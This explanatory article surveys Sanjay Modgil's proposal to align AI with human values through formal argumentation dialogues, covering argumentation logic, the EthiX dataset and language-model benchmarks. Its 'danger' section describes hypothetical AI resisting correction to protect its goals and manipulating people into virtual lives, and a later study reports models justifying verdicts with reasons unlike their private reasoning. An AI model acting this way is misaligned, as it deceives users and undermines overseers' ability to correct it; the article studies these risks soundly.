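# Sanjay Modgil's case for aligning AI with human values through dialogue

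## Why does Modgil want people and AI systems to argue about values?

Value alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue their goals in ways that accord with human values. One approach is to write ethical rules into the system, and another is to have the system learn what people value by observing and questioning them. Sanjay Modgil, a logician and AI researcher at King's College London, proposes that people and AI systems should also reason together about ethical decisions, exchanging arguments and counter-arguments under formal rules. He claims that such dialogue can contribute to alignment, not that it is sufficient. His main reason is that people are often unsure how to settle hard ethical questions, and an AI system cannot learn answers from them that they do not have.

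Modgil came to the problem from logic. His home page lists him as Reader in Artificial Intelligence at King's and visiting professor in the philosophy department of the University of Milan. Much of his research concerns non-monotonic logics, in which new information can overturn a conclusion already drawn, and argumentation theory, which treats such reasoning as a contest between arguments and counter-arguments. His 2009 paper on reasoning about preferences won a Prominent Paper Award from the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2014. In *Logic, Argument and Dialectic*, an outline of his work for a lecture in Vienna, Modgil (2018) named two challenges for the field. Existing models assume reasoners with unlimited resources, but real reasoners have limited ones. The models also need to be extended to cover conflicts between values, which matter most when agents deliberate about actions with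 a moral dimension.

Modgil's papers on alignment begin in 2017. In *Recent Publications*, he lists an extended abstract, written for a meeting in Lisbon that year, on how logic-based argument and dialogue bear on the "value loading problem", his other name for value alignment. In November 2017, at a workshop in Larnaca, Cyprus, Modgil (2017) presented *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, a position paper that gives his fullest statement of why people and AI systems should argue about values. "Many Kinds of Minds are Better than One: Value Alignment Through Dialogue" followed at the 2018 Workshop on Argumentation and Philosophy. In May 2024, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024) published *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, which adapts the proposal to large language models.

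### The danger

The worry behind Modgil's 2017 position paper, *Dialogical Scaffolding*, is that a machine far more capable than people, acting on its own in an open environment, might achieve its goal to the letter and still go against its operators' intentions, or even their interests. Modgil takes this worry from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), and from other researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories similarly cause harm while obeying laws intended to guarantee ethical conduct.

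Modgil gives two reasons why the problem has become more urgent. First, learning systems typically find ways to reach their goals that nobody foresaw. Second, almost any goal gives a capable system reason to adopt what Bostrom calls instrumental goals: to preserve itself, keep its present goal, become more intelligent, perfect its technology and acquire resources. A system is less likely to achieve its current goal if people switch it off or redirect it, so it has a reason to resist correction.

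In Modgil's own example, operators give future AI systems the benign-sounding instruction to maximise human happiness. The systems share the current scientific understanding that happiness is subjective well-being, that brain chemistry mediates it, and that changes in people's outward circumstances affect it rather little. Improving the outside world would then seem an inefficient way to make people happier. The systems might instead develop virtual reality, exploit the existing trend towards online dating and friendship, and manipulate people, for their own good, into living more and more of their lives in virtual worlds.

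Nothing has malfunctioned in this story, and people may well be happier by the operators' measure. If something has gone wrong, it is because the measure omits things people care about besides feeling happy. People would disagree about what those things are and how much they matter. The example also poses a problem for any system that learns values by watching behaviour, because the drift online would count as evidence that people want more of the same.

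### Rules that fail

In *Rules are Made to be Broken* (2016), Modgil and Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, argue against relying on rules to make software agents respect norms. Designers either make the forbidden action impossible or give the agent rules to follow, often with sanctions for breaking them. Bench-Capon and Modgil illustrate the problem with the first method using an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which a town puts up bollards to keep vehicles out of a park. Someone in the park then has a heart attack, and the bollards keep out the ambulance. The norm was meant to keep park users safe, but here it endangers one of them. Explicit rules have the same weakness, and the threat of punishment can make matters worse by discouraging an agent from breaking a rule when it should.

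Both methods may work in a closed system simple enough for its designer to model every situation, but they cannot cope reliably with unforeseen ones. In a longer version, *When and How to Violate Norms*, Bench-Capon and Modgil add an example from ordinary driving. British law requires drivers to keep left, which helps keep traffic safe and moving. But parked cars, roadworks and slow cyclists force drivers to move over to the right on almost every journey.

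Their remedy is to let agents reason from the values behind the norms, ranking some values above others. The difficulty then lies largely in deciding which values are at stake and how to rank them, as their discussion of Aesop's fable illustrates. The grasshopper has sung all summer and begs the ant for food in winter. If refusing serves only the ant's pleasure and giving saves the grasshopper's life, the ant ought to give. If refusing serves justice and giving serves mercy, refusal is easier to defend, since a society needs its members to work in the summer.

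Bench-Capon and Modgil suggested drawing rankings of values from court decisions and a culture's stories. They did not propose machine learning, because norms extracted from data get their authority from the number of cases that support them, whereas the exceptional case is what matters when an agent must decide whether to break a rule. They also acknowledged that more than one ranking may be morally acceptable, and that giving every agent the same one would impose the designer's view of morality. They mentioned dialogue as one of several ways rankings might emerge, and this idea became central to Modgil's argument a year later.

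### What observation cannot supply

By 2017, many researchers had turned from writing values down to having machines learn them. In inverse reinforcement learning, an AI system observes a person's behaviour and infers a reward function, a numerical account of what the person is trying to achieve. Russell and others proposed giving systems an incentive to observe people and ask them questions. Modgil argues that this programme assumes that actions reveal preferences, and through them values, and that people are informed and capable enough to rule definitively on ethical matters.

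Modgil thinks that AI systems cannot, in general, rely on learning values by observing people or asking them. People do not always behave ethically, so a system that copied the values implicit in their conduct would copy their failings too. To discount bad behaviour, the system would need a standard for identifying it, and that standard is part of what it was supposed to learn. Asking people directly helps only when they know the answer, and Modgil observes that they are often uncertain, especially about technologies that have no precedent.

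He argues that people and AI systems should approach such questions as people already approach ethically difficult choices, by exchanging arguments until they can decide. His precedent is the British government's appointment of the moral philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee of inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology. The committee's work led to a 1990 Act of Parliament that governs fertility treatment and experiments on human embryos. A record of past behaviour would have been a poor guide, because the technology had created choices that earlier generations never faced. The precedent supports Modgil's claim that societies turn to organised argument in this situation and that argument can end in a workable decision, but the Act's existence is not evidence that the decision was right.

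Modgil calls the corresponding exchange between people and machines "value deliberation", to contrast it with value learning. In value learning, the AI system treats the person as a source of evidence and draws the conclusions itself. In value deliberation, both give reasons, and either can challenge the other's.

AI systems have far better access to information than people and, Modgil expects, can look further into the future, while people supply the values. He suggests that together they may decide ethical issues better than people would without AI support. In the happiness case, an AI system might explain where its plan would lead over several decades, and people might say what they would object to in such a life before the plan went ahead. Modgil describes this process as a continuing "inculturation" of AI and compares it to how human societies gradually acquire their norms.

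### Why argument should improve the answer

Modgil draws on psychology to answer a possible objection, that people argue badly and would only make more mistakes if a machine joined in. In *Why do humans reason* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that reasoning evolved mainly for producing and evaluating arguments in communication. On their account, listeners gain a great deal from what others tell them, but dishonest speakers can exploit them. Listeners therefore benefit from what Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance, which means judging how far to trust the speaker and checking whether the message fits what they already believe. A speaker who cannot rely on trust then has to offer reasons, which the listener has to assess.

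If that is what reasoning is for, confirmation bias is easier to explain. Someone who wants to convince others will look for supporting arguments and neglect the rest. This does more damage when a person thinks alone, with nobody to supply the missing objections, than in a group, where each participant looks for weaknesses in the others' arguments.

The most striking evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which participants choose which cards to turn over to test a rule about what is printed on them. About 10 per cent of people solve it alone, while the success rate in groups was about 80 per cent. Mercier and Sperber rejected the idea that group members were simply deferring to whoever seemed cleverest, because transcripts show that most participants changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them that their first answer was wrong. In other experiments,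 groups did better than their best member and sometimes found the right answer when no member had started with it.

These results give Modgil good reason to distrust solitary reasoning, but weaker support for the idea that discussion improves ethical decisions. The Wason task has a demonstrably correct answer, so a participant who sees it can show the others why it is correct. Nobody can do quite the same for the question of whether embryo research is permissible. On moral matters, Mercier and Sperber's review mostly documents failures of solitary reasoning, including people's habit of reasoning their way to excuses for acts they would otherwise feel were unfair or immoral. They also report that discussion tends to harden opinion when the members of a group already agree, so an AI system that mostly agreed with its user would bring little of the benefit.

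Modgil adds a condition to the theory that dialogue improves reasoning: the participants must share an interest in finding the truth or making the right decision. People working on a card puzzle easily meet this condition, but an AI system might not if it has instrumental reasons to protect its present goal.

The psychology also supports only half of the proposal. Modgil uses it to argue that computer-supported dialogue would help *people* reason, such as medical students defending a diagnosis for practice or citizens deliberating about policy. "Scaffolding" in his title is a teaching term for such support. He relies on his case against rules and against learning from behaviour alone to argue for the other half, which is using dialogue to bring human values into machines' decisions.

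### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

That case needs some adjustment for later forms of value learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues at Berkeley, defines value alignment as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive rewards according to the human's reward function, but the robot does not initially know that function. Because they share the same reward, the human benefits from helping the robot learn it. The team proved that a human who acts as well as possible in isolation is not playing the joint game optimally. In optimal play, the human teaches, the robot actively learns, and some actions are meant to communicate. One can compute optimal play by converting the game into a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions with incomplete information.

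This meets part of Modgil's objection, since the robot no longer has to treat ordinary conduct as an accurate record of what people value. But it doesn't solve the problem of uncertainty, because the human in the game has a reward function from the start and only the robot doesn't know it. The members of the Warnock committee had no settled answer of their own to teach.

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues nevertheless build on the cooperative approach, which they count among the most prominent emerging solutions to value alignment. In their description, the AI system remains permanently uncertain about human values and makes learning them its primary goal, through observation, questions and instruction. They compare this to how young children learn values, but note that nobody expects a small child to carry out complex tasks, some of them beyond adult ability, while its moral education is still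 under way. An AI system would have to learn values while doing its job, so it would need to draw ethically relevant information out of people as it works, and dialogue is a natural way to do so. In one of their examples, a travel assistant asks its user why she prefers Miami to Dubai and learns that her reason is an objection to labour practices, which her choice of beach resort would not have revealed.

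In 2017 Modgil contrasted value deliberation with value learning and proposed deliberation as a response to the limits of learning. In the 2024 version, the AI system learns from the deliberation. People refine their ethical positions in dialogue with an AI partner, which explores the possible positions with them without trying to persuade them of any one. The AI system then learns the refined values, including some it helped to form, for use in later decisions.

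## How would a dialogue settle a conflict of values?

When the travel assistant's user objects to labour practices in Dubai, she gives a reason against one holiday and, indirectly, for the other. Modgil's proposal needs rules for deciding when such a reason is enough and what happens if someone counters it. The rules start from the idea in Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995) that whether an argument stands depends on which arguments attack it and what can be said against those attackers.

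### Attack, defeat and defence

An argument framework is a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which. X attacks Y, written X → Y, when, for example, X's conclusion contradicts one of Y's premises. Later versions of the theory add preferences between arguments, written X ≺ Y when Y is preferred to X. X then defeats Y exactly when X → Y and not X ≺ Y. An argument can therefore attack one that is preferred to it without defeating it. If two arguments attack each other and neither is preferred, each defeats the other.

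A defeated argument can still be accepted if other arguments defend it. A set of arguments E defends X when, for every Y that defeats X, some Z in E defeats Y. A set is a complete position if its members do not defeat one another, it defends all of them, and it includes every argument it defends. The smallest complete position is the grounded set. In simple cases, one can find it by starting with the arguments that nothing defeats, adding whatever the set defends, and repeating until there is nothing to add. A complete position that cannot be enlarged is a preferred set (the name does not refer to preferences between arguments). A framework may have several preferred sets, each representing a coherent point of view.

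In the holiday example, A is the argument for Dubai and B is the argument for Miami. The user can take only one of the holidays, so A and B attack each other. The grounded set is empty and there are two preferred sets, {A} and {B}. The user then offers C, that Dubai has unethical labour practices according to Amnesty International. C attacks A, although Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues mistakenly swap the letters A and B in their explanation. Nothing attacks C, so it belongs to the grounded set. C also defends B by defeating A, so the grounded set is {B, C} and the assistant should book Miami.

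This assumes that the objection is strong enough to count. Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, made that depend on the audience. He attached to each argument the value it promotes and let an attack fail whenever the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. For a traveller who cares more about pleasure than about workers' rights, C no longer defeats A, and Dubai and Miami are tied again. C stays in the grounded set, so this traveller has to accept that the labour practices are unethical but can still go to Dubai.

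### Where the arguments come from

A person and an AI system also need some shared understanding of what a complete argument looks like and which objections are relevant. Modgil borrows argument schemes from informal logic, where the philosopher Douglas Walton did much to develop them. In the scheme for action, the reason for doing Act in circumstances S is that it would achieve a goal G, which promotes a value V. In the argument for Dubai, S includes the user's budget and her tastes in weather and landscape, G is going on holiday, and V is pleasure.

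This scheme has sixteen critical questions. Participants can use some of them to request support for a claim. If someone argues for a lockdown on the grounds that there is a pandemic, another participant can ask whether there is one, and the argument is not justified until someone provides evidence. Other questions lead to counter-arguments. The traveller's objection, for example, answers the question of whether the action demotes some other value. Her objection also follows a second scheme, argument from expert opinion, which has its own critical questions that the assistant could use to challenge her.

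If she had said only that Dubai has unethical labour practices, C would have been an incomplete argument. The assistant could then have asked why she thinks so, and C would not defeat A until someone supplied the evidence. She could also have put the point as a question and left the assistant to find the evidence, and they would then have built the argument together.

Modgil turns such exchanges into logic using ASPIC+, a framework he developed with the logician Henry Prakken for building arguments out of premises and rules. *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+* (Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, 2024) describes strict rules, defeasible rules, which can have exceptions, and three kinds of attack. In the holiday case, the assistant could undermine C by denying that Amnesty ever made the statement. It could rebut C with evidence that conditions for workers in Dubai are good. Or it could undercut C by showing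 that Amnesty had no means of investigating, so its statement is not a reliable guide on this point. A preference can block the first two, but an undercut succeeds regardless, because it removes the link between premise and conclusion. Modgil favours ASPIC+ partly because it comes with conditions that keep the conclusions of any accepted set of arguments consistent.

### From conversation to framework

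The framework grows during a conversation. Each participant starts with private beliefs, and whatever they claim or argue goes into a public store. Either side can use anything in that store, including premises the other supplied. Every move after the first replies to an earlier one, so the conversation forms a tree.

A "why?" counts as an attack on the claim it questions, since whoever made the claim must now give a reason. Giving the reason counts as an attack on the "why?". Modgil's detailed rules in *Towards a General Framework for Dialogues that Accommodate Reasoning About Preferences* (2017) also remove a questioned premise from the public store until the speaker who stated it backs it up.

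To see who is ahead, one marks the last reply on every branch as winning and works back towards the first move. A move is winning if all the attacking replies to it are losing, and losing otherwise. For example, the traveller states her preference for Miami, the assistant asks why, and she cites Amnesty. Her citation is winning, so the "why?" is losing and her original claim is winning. If she had ignored the question, her claim would be losing. One can read off a verdict at any point, but it is provisional because each new move can change the marks.

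### Arguing about which value comes first

In Bench-Capon's 2003 scheme, each audience starts with its own ranking of values. Most other formal models of dialogue also treated preferences as fixed and agreed beforehand. But people dispute rankings too, and Modgil extended Dung's theory to let them do so. In an extended framework, a preference argument attacks the attack between two arguments rather than either argument. An argument that A should outweigh B cancels B's attack on A and leaves A's attack on B in place.

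Modgil illustrates this with a dispute about the weather in London. One speaker expects a dry day because CNN forecast sunshine, and the other expects rain because the BBC forecast it. The first replies that CNN is statistically more accurate, which cancels the BBC argument's attack. The second replies that the BBC is more trustworthy, which cancels the CNN argument's attack. The speakers are now tied over which forecaster to prefer. The first speaker then argues that statistics are a more rigorous basis for comparison than instincts about trust. This resolves the tie in favour of CNN, so the prediction of a dry day is justified.

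Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues apply the same method to a moral dispute. They imagine a "Socratic" language model talking with a woman who proposes making abortion illegal. They admit that this is not a typical decision, but it tests several parts of the logic at once. She gives no reason at first, so the model asks why, and she answers that abortion is the early termination of life. The model asks what follows from that, and she says that all humans have a right to life. Her answers complete an argument, A, which uses a variant of the scheme for action that appeals to a right instead of a value. Neither side has yet argued against A, so her proposal is winning.

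The model next asks about a woman's right to choose. This is a critical question for the new scheme, which asks whether the action violates some other right. It is also an incomplete argument, and the woman asks what it means. The model then spells out argument B, that her case appeals to the right to life but a ban would violate the right to choose. A and B attack each other and nobody has ranked the two rights, so the grounded set is empty and neither argument is justified.

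She replies that the right to life takes precedence. This preference argument cancels B's attack on A, while A's attack on B still succeeds. The grounded set now contains A and the preference argument, so her proposal is winning again. Then the model asks why life should take precedence. Her preference is suspended until she gives a reason, so B's attack succeeds again and her proposal is no longer winning.

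Suppose she does give a reason, and the reply is an equally well-supported argument that the right to choose should take precedence. The two preference arguments each cancel one of the attacks between A and B, but they also defeat each other, so the grounded set is empty again. A further argument broke the tie in the weather dispute, but Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues suppose that none does here, which they consider typical of appeals to rights.

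Whether a deadlock counts against the person proposing a change depends on the standard of evaluation, which somebody has to choose before the dialogue starts. Under the grounded standard, she has failed to establish her proposal. Under a standard that only requires a position to belong to some preferred set, both positions are defensible, because there are two preferred sets, one containing A with the preference for life and the other containing B with the preference for choice.

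### Catching a contradiction

The model can also test her principle without appealing to a competing right. After she says that all humans have a right to life, it could ask whether she supports the death penalty. If she does, it can point out the contradiction. In the example, she responds by refining her principle to say that all humans have a right to life except those who take the life of another.

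The contradiction shows that she cannot keep all her commitments, but not which one she should give up. She could equally have kept the principle and given up her support for the death penalty. Her refinement also does not affect her case against abortion, since the exception does not cover the unborn. She gains a more accurate statement of what she believes, which an AI system would also need to learn her values from the conversation.

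This Socratic move is awkward for standard accounts of argument based on classical logic, because they require someone to check that an argument's premises are consistent before anyone can use it. Such checks can take far more computation than real reasoners have. In *A dialectical formalisation of preferred subtheories reasoning under resource bounds*, Van Berkel, D'Agostino and Modgil (2025) drop the check and let an opponent expose the inconsistency in debate. They distinguish the premises a speaker is committed to from those she only supposes for the sake of argument. The model can therefore suppose that every human has a right to life and that the death penalty is acceptable, and derive a contradiction without committing itself to either claim. As of 2024, there was still no formal account of how the speaker should then revise her beliefs.

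### What the logic guarantees

Marking moves as winning or losing is of little use if a speaker can win with a conclusion that her premises do not support. Logicians therefore look for a correspondence result, which would show that a claim wins the dialogue exactly when it follows, by the logic used, from what the participants have said. If B now stands for the contents of the public store and α for the claim, α is winning if and only if B |∼ α. The symbol |∼ means "follows, unless something overrides it", as in the non-monotonic logics that Modgil studies. Prakken proved a result of this kind in 2005 for dialogues evaluated by the grounded standard, with preferences fixed in advance.

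The result holds only if the participants make every relevant move that the rules allow. If the store contains the material for a decisive objection and nobody raises it, a claim can be marked as winning even though it does not follow. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues also require participants to be honest. Honesty matters most when the dialogue is meant to draw on everything the participants believe, since the public store shows only what they choose to say.

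Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee covers the reasoning, not the truth of the premises. If two participants agree that the interests of some group of people do not matter, and nobody questions it, the logic will derive whatever follows from that premise. In the holiday case, Miami wins because of a report that neither party has checked. Modgil's account of why people should argue with AI systems depends on someone challenging such premises, since the logic can only take a challenge into account once it has been made.

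The guarantee is incomplete for preference arguments. In *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Bench-Capon showed how to rewrite extended frameworks containing arguments about values as ordinary Dung frameworks, and proved that the translation is sound and complete. This result covers a fixed collection of arguments. A live dialogue is harder because it has unanswered questions and arguments completed in stages. In 2017 Modgil only conjectured that the correspondence holds for live dialogues, leaving the proof to future work, and the 2024 paper still lists it as something to be shown.

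No proof seems to have appeared since. The closest later result is from van Berkel and colleagues, who proved soundness and completeness for one form of reasoning under limited resources. But their proof uses a ranking of beliefs given in advance, and they too left dialogues for later work. The conjecture is plausible, given how much has been proved for fixed preferences. But disputes about values are largely disputes about preferences, so the proposal most needs a proof for the case where preferences are themselves open to dispute.

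### Inquiry instead of persuasion

Modgil's 2017 rules describe a persuasion dialogue, in which a proponent tries to win over an opponent. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues replace it with inquiry dialogue, where the participants build and test arguments together to find the best answer. One reason is that persuasion is adversarial, and they want the person and the AI system to reason jointly about a decision. A persuader who notices a flaw in her own case also has an incentive to hide it. It is therefore odd to assume honesty and completeness in persuasion, whereas an inquirer who wants the right answer has reason to provide both.

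An inquiry needs different rules from a persuasion dialogue. In persuasion, each side constructs its own arguments and may not attack them. In an inquiry, one participant can supply a premise for an argument another began, and participants can attack their own arguments. Formal models of inquiry with proven correspondence results are scarce, and none yet combines these moves with arguments about preferences. Proving the 2017 conjecture would therefore not be enough, because its rules are for persuasion.

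Inquiry also changes what the AI system should do when values remain in conflict. In the abortion example, the disagreement over rights stays unresolved and the conversation turns to consequences. When asked for evidence on the good and bad effects of legalising or prohibiting abortion, the model supplies studies showing that the right to choose reduces poverty in developing countries, and articles discussing those findings. The model is supposed to explore the question with her, not persuade her, but the example makes that distinction look hard to keep. The one finding the model reports favours the side she opposes, and a reader who saw only the transcript could easily take it for an attempt at persuasion.

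There is a good case for leaving such conflicts unresolved. Bench-Capon, following the legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman, holds that people can disagree about what to do without having made any error of logic or calculation. Two people can agree that higher taxes would increase equality and lower taxes would encourage enterprise, value both equality and enterprise, and still vote differently because they rank the two differently. If a dialogue always had to produce a winner, and neither participant had given a sufficient reason for a ranking, the ranking would come from whoever designed the system. Bench-Capon also showed that some arguments are acceptable however an audience ranks the values involved, so people can sometimes agree on a decision without agreeing on what matters most.

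If they cannot, the AI system may still have to act. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues point to philosophical work on moral uncertainty, which combines what several ethical theories imply instead of picking one theory. They propose further argument schemes for comparing and combining these implications within the dialogue. A participant could then challenge the weight given to each theory, as the woman's ranking of the two rights was challenged in the example.

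## What has been built so far, and who has taken up the idea?

Nobody seems to have built a complete system for value deliberation between people and AI, but researchers have worked on most of the parts. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues set out six requirements in their 2024 roadmap. The AI system should choose its moves strategically and help people complete incomplete arguments. It needs argument schemes and critical questions for ethics, and others for comparing ethical judgements. The dialogue should allow moves that change what the participants believe, such as pointing out a contradiction. Logicians should prove that the verdicts follow from what the participants have said, even when they argue about preferences. Most published progress since then has been on the argument schemes.

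### Incomplete arguments and missing proofs

By 2024, logicians had made the most progress on incomplete arguments. Andreas Xydis, working with Modgil, Christopher Hampson and Elizabeth Black, published three papers on them between 2020 and 2022. According to Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, this work provides a correspondence result for dialogues containing such arguments. The 2022 paper deals with misunderstandings. If the traveller says only that Dubai has unethical labour practices, the assistant might assume that she read this in a newspaper and attack the newspaper's reliability. But she was relying on Amnesty, so she needs a way to correct the assistant's mistake about what her argument was.

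Xydis's dialogues handle incomplete arguments, but they use the standard version of ASPIC+, in which participants cannot argue about preferences. Modgil's 2017 rules allow arguments about preferences but not incomplete arguments. The abortion example needs both features, because the woman gives her argument in pieces and then ranks one right above another. The roadmap describes combining the two as a significant next step, but no combined system seems to have appeared.

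The proof covering preferences is still missing, as is an account of how people should revise their beliefs after someone exposes a contradiction. Modgil's publication list includes several logic papers from 2024 and 2025, mostly on proof theory and reasoning with limited resources. In their 2009 work on inquiry dialogue, Elizabeth Black and Anthony Hunter showed how agents can build arguments together as well as challenge them. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) proposed an inquiry dialogue for experts who make recommendations jointly.

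### A dataset of ethical arguments

Walton's schemes cover argument in general, and Modgil's earlier work on medical decisions had shown that a specialised field needs schemes of its own. In 2022, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil began looking for the schemes that people use in moral debates in *Towards an Argument Scheme Classification for Ethical Reasoning*. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) describes the plan to reconcile two existing classifications, combine some of their schemes into hybrids, and write new ones.

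The main product so far is *EthiX* (2024), a dataset by Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil. It contains 686 arguments from 22 debates on Kialo, a website where users post short arguments for and against a claim. The topics include abortion, euthanasia, the trolley problem and whether anyone should create artificial general intelligence. Annotators matched each argument to one of Walton's schemes using a decision tree, which starts with whether the argument relies on a source's opinion or character. The team found 45 of his 60 or so schemes and kept the eight most common. In 52 per cent of cases the conclusion was unstated, and the annotator had to supply it from the debate before classifying the argument.

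Even trained people disagree about the labels. A doctoral student independently labelled three of the debates, about 13 per cent of the arguments. Agreement was 0.523 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some arguments fit two schemes equally well. In the abortion debate, one Kialo user cited the war on drugs to show that prohibition does not work. This could be an example supporting a general rule about prohibition, or an analogy between drugs and abortion. The choice affects how a dialogue continues, because someone responding to an example might ask whether the war on drugs is typical, while someone responding to an analogy might ask whether drugs and abortion are alike.

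The team then trained six older language models, including BERT, on 70 per cent of the arguments and tested them on another 20 per cent. The team measured performance by macro F1, the average of a model's scores for each scheme, where 1 means no mistakes. One model, ERNIE, scored 0.63, the others 0.55 or less, and random guessing 0.08. When the team held back a whole debate for testing, so that the topic was new to the model, ERNIE's average fell to 0.52.

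EthiX records how people argue about ethics. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues were also developing schemes to guide how people should argue, based on consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics. Virtue ethics would allow some attacks on a speaker's character, which logic textbooks usually treat as fallacies. For example, if someone defended an act by its good consequences, an opponent might reply that only a callous person would argue that way. The group does not seem to have published a finished set of these schemes.

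### Can language models recognise the schemes?

Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?*, gave seven language models an argument and the question under debate, and asked them to name the argument scheme it used. They merged the schemes for arguments from good and bad consequences into one, which left seven schemes. Some prompts contained no examples, and others contained two for each scheme. The team also tried adding formal definitions and descriptions written by ChatGPT, and having the model reason step by step. For comparison, they used a second set of arguments written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives each model's best macro F1 across all prompts.

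| Model | EthiX, seven schemes | EthiX, four schemes | Machine-written arguments, same four schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Grok-2 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.79 |

Examples helped more than definitions. On the seven schemes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.56 with neither, 0.61 with examples alone, and 0.65 with examples and ChatGPT's descriptions. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its score.

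The machine-written arguments were easy to classify because their wording makes the scheme almost explicit. One consists of a statement that Nora Volkow is an expert in neuroscience and drug abuse research, her assertion, and the conclusion. A Kialo user writes only that masks reduce Covid transmission according to the World Health Organization, which could be an appeal to the organisation's authority or to the benefits of masks. Models often misclassified arguments from expert opinion as arguments from consequences or from example. Arguments from cause to effect were the hardest for them, since causes also appear in many other schemes. The two annotators of EthiX had also disagreed about these arguments, so some of the models' errors may reflect doubtful labels.

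Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.62 on arguments with unstated parts, almost as high as on the full set. This is only somewhat encouraging for the requirement on incomplete arguments, because the missing part was usually the conclusion, which a reader can infer from the debate question, and the models did not have to write it out. An assistant that has to supply a missing premise faces a different and probably harder task.

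All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. Nobody seems to have published EthiX scores for 2026 models, so the table is weak evidence of what current systems can do. Some researchers already use models for the task. *R-Debater* (2025), a system for generating debates, includes a component that labels every scheme in a speech and gives a short reason for each label.

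### Asking and answering critical questions

Once a model has identified an argument's scheme, it can ask the critical questions that go with that scheme. In 2024, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues reported that language models could generate example dialogues but were still limited in identifying which critical question an argument answers. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) made writing such questions a separate task, using material from American election debates and the British discussion programme *Moral Maze*. A competition on the task followed in 2025, and the winning entry, *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), used language models to generate questions and then select among them.

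Choosing good questions about one passage is a small part of choosing moves strategically. In a long dialogue, the AI system must also decide when to probe further and when to steer towards a conclusion. The roadmap compares this to searching a game tree, as a chess program does, with each scheme or critical question as a possible move. It also proposes separate components to manage the dialogue and enforce its rules, but the group has not reported building them.

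More recently, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) tested how models answer critical questions about their own moral judgements. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, they gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scheme behind each model's verdict and reworded that scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma. After the model replied, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether its claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Where the researchers had access to both the private reasoning before a verdict and the justification given to the user, they analysed the two separately.

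Average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 out of 1, so the models could generally defend what they had said. About 18 per cent of the scored defences failed at least one criterion. The failure rate was 1.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 54.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although both models were judging a contest they also took part in.

A model with a high failure rate here may still be a good partner in an inquiry. Most of the weak defences qualified the original claim after a challenge, and only 2.1 per cent of all defences contradicted or abandoned it. An honest inquirer should narrow a claim when she meets a good objection. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring cannot distinguish a justified concession from an evasive one. A system for value deliberation would have to make that distinction, since it is supposed to help people and AI systems revise their beliefs for good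 reasons.

The researchers also found that, on at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each model whose reasoning they could read justified its verdict with a different scheme from the one in its reasoning. The models appealed to consequences more often, and to values less often, in their justifications than in their reasoning. A person who challenged a model's justification might therefore be challenging an argument that had played little part in the decision.

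### Acting under several ethical theories

The requirement for comparing ethical judgements has two parts. The first is to give people schemes for arguing about how much each judgement should count. *Debating Ethics*, a poster about the King's project, lists such schemes among its next steps, and according to the roadmap, the group's unfinished classification includes some. The second is to determine what an AI system should do once it has weighed the theories. Modgil has worked on this with Jazon Szabo.

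A standard method scores each action under every moral theory and multiplies each score by one's credence, or degree of confidence, in that theory. The system then chooses the action with the highest total. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2024), Szabo, Jose Such, Natalia Criado and Modgil address a weakness of this method. A theory in which one has very little confidence can still determine the decision if its scores are extreme enough.

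Suppose a care assistant is deciding whether to tell a patient a comforting lie. It has 95 per cent credence in a theory under which the lie scores 10, and 5 per cent in a theory under which it scores −1,000. Telling the truth scores 0 under both. The lie's expected score is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−1,000) = −40.5, so the assistant tells the truth, even though it is 95 per cent confident in a theory under which lying is better.

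Szabo and his co-authors define fanaticism mathematically and propose rules that avoid it. One is to choose the action with the highest median score. In the example, the lie's median is 10 and the truth's is 0, so the assistant lies. But the size of the minority theory's objection then has no effect. Changing it from −1,000 to −1,000,000 would leave the decision the same, so the assistant would disregard a 5 per cent chance of doing something terrible.

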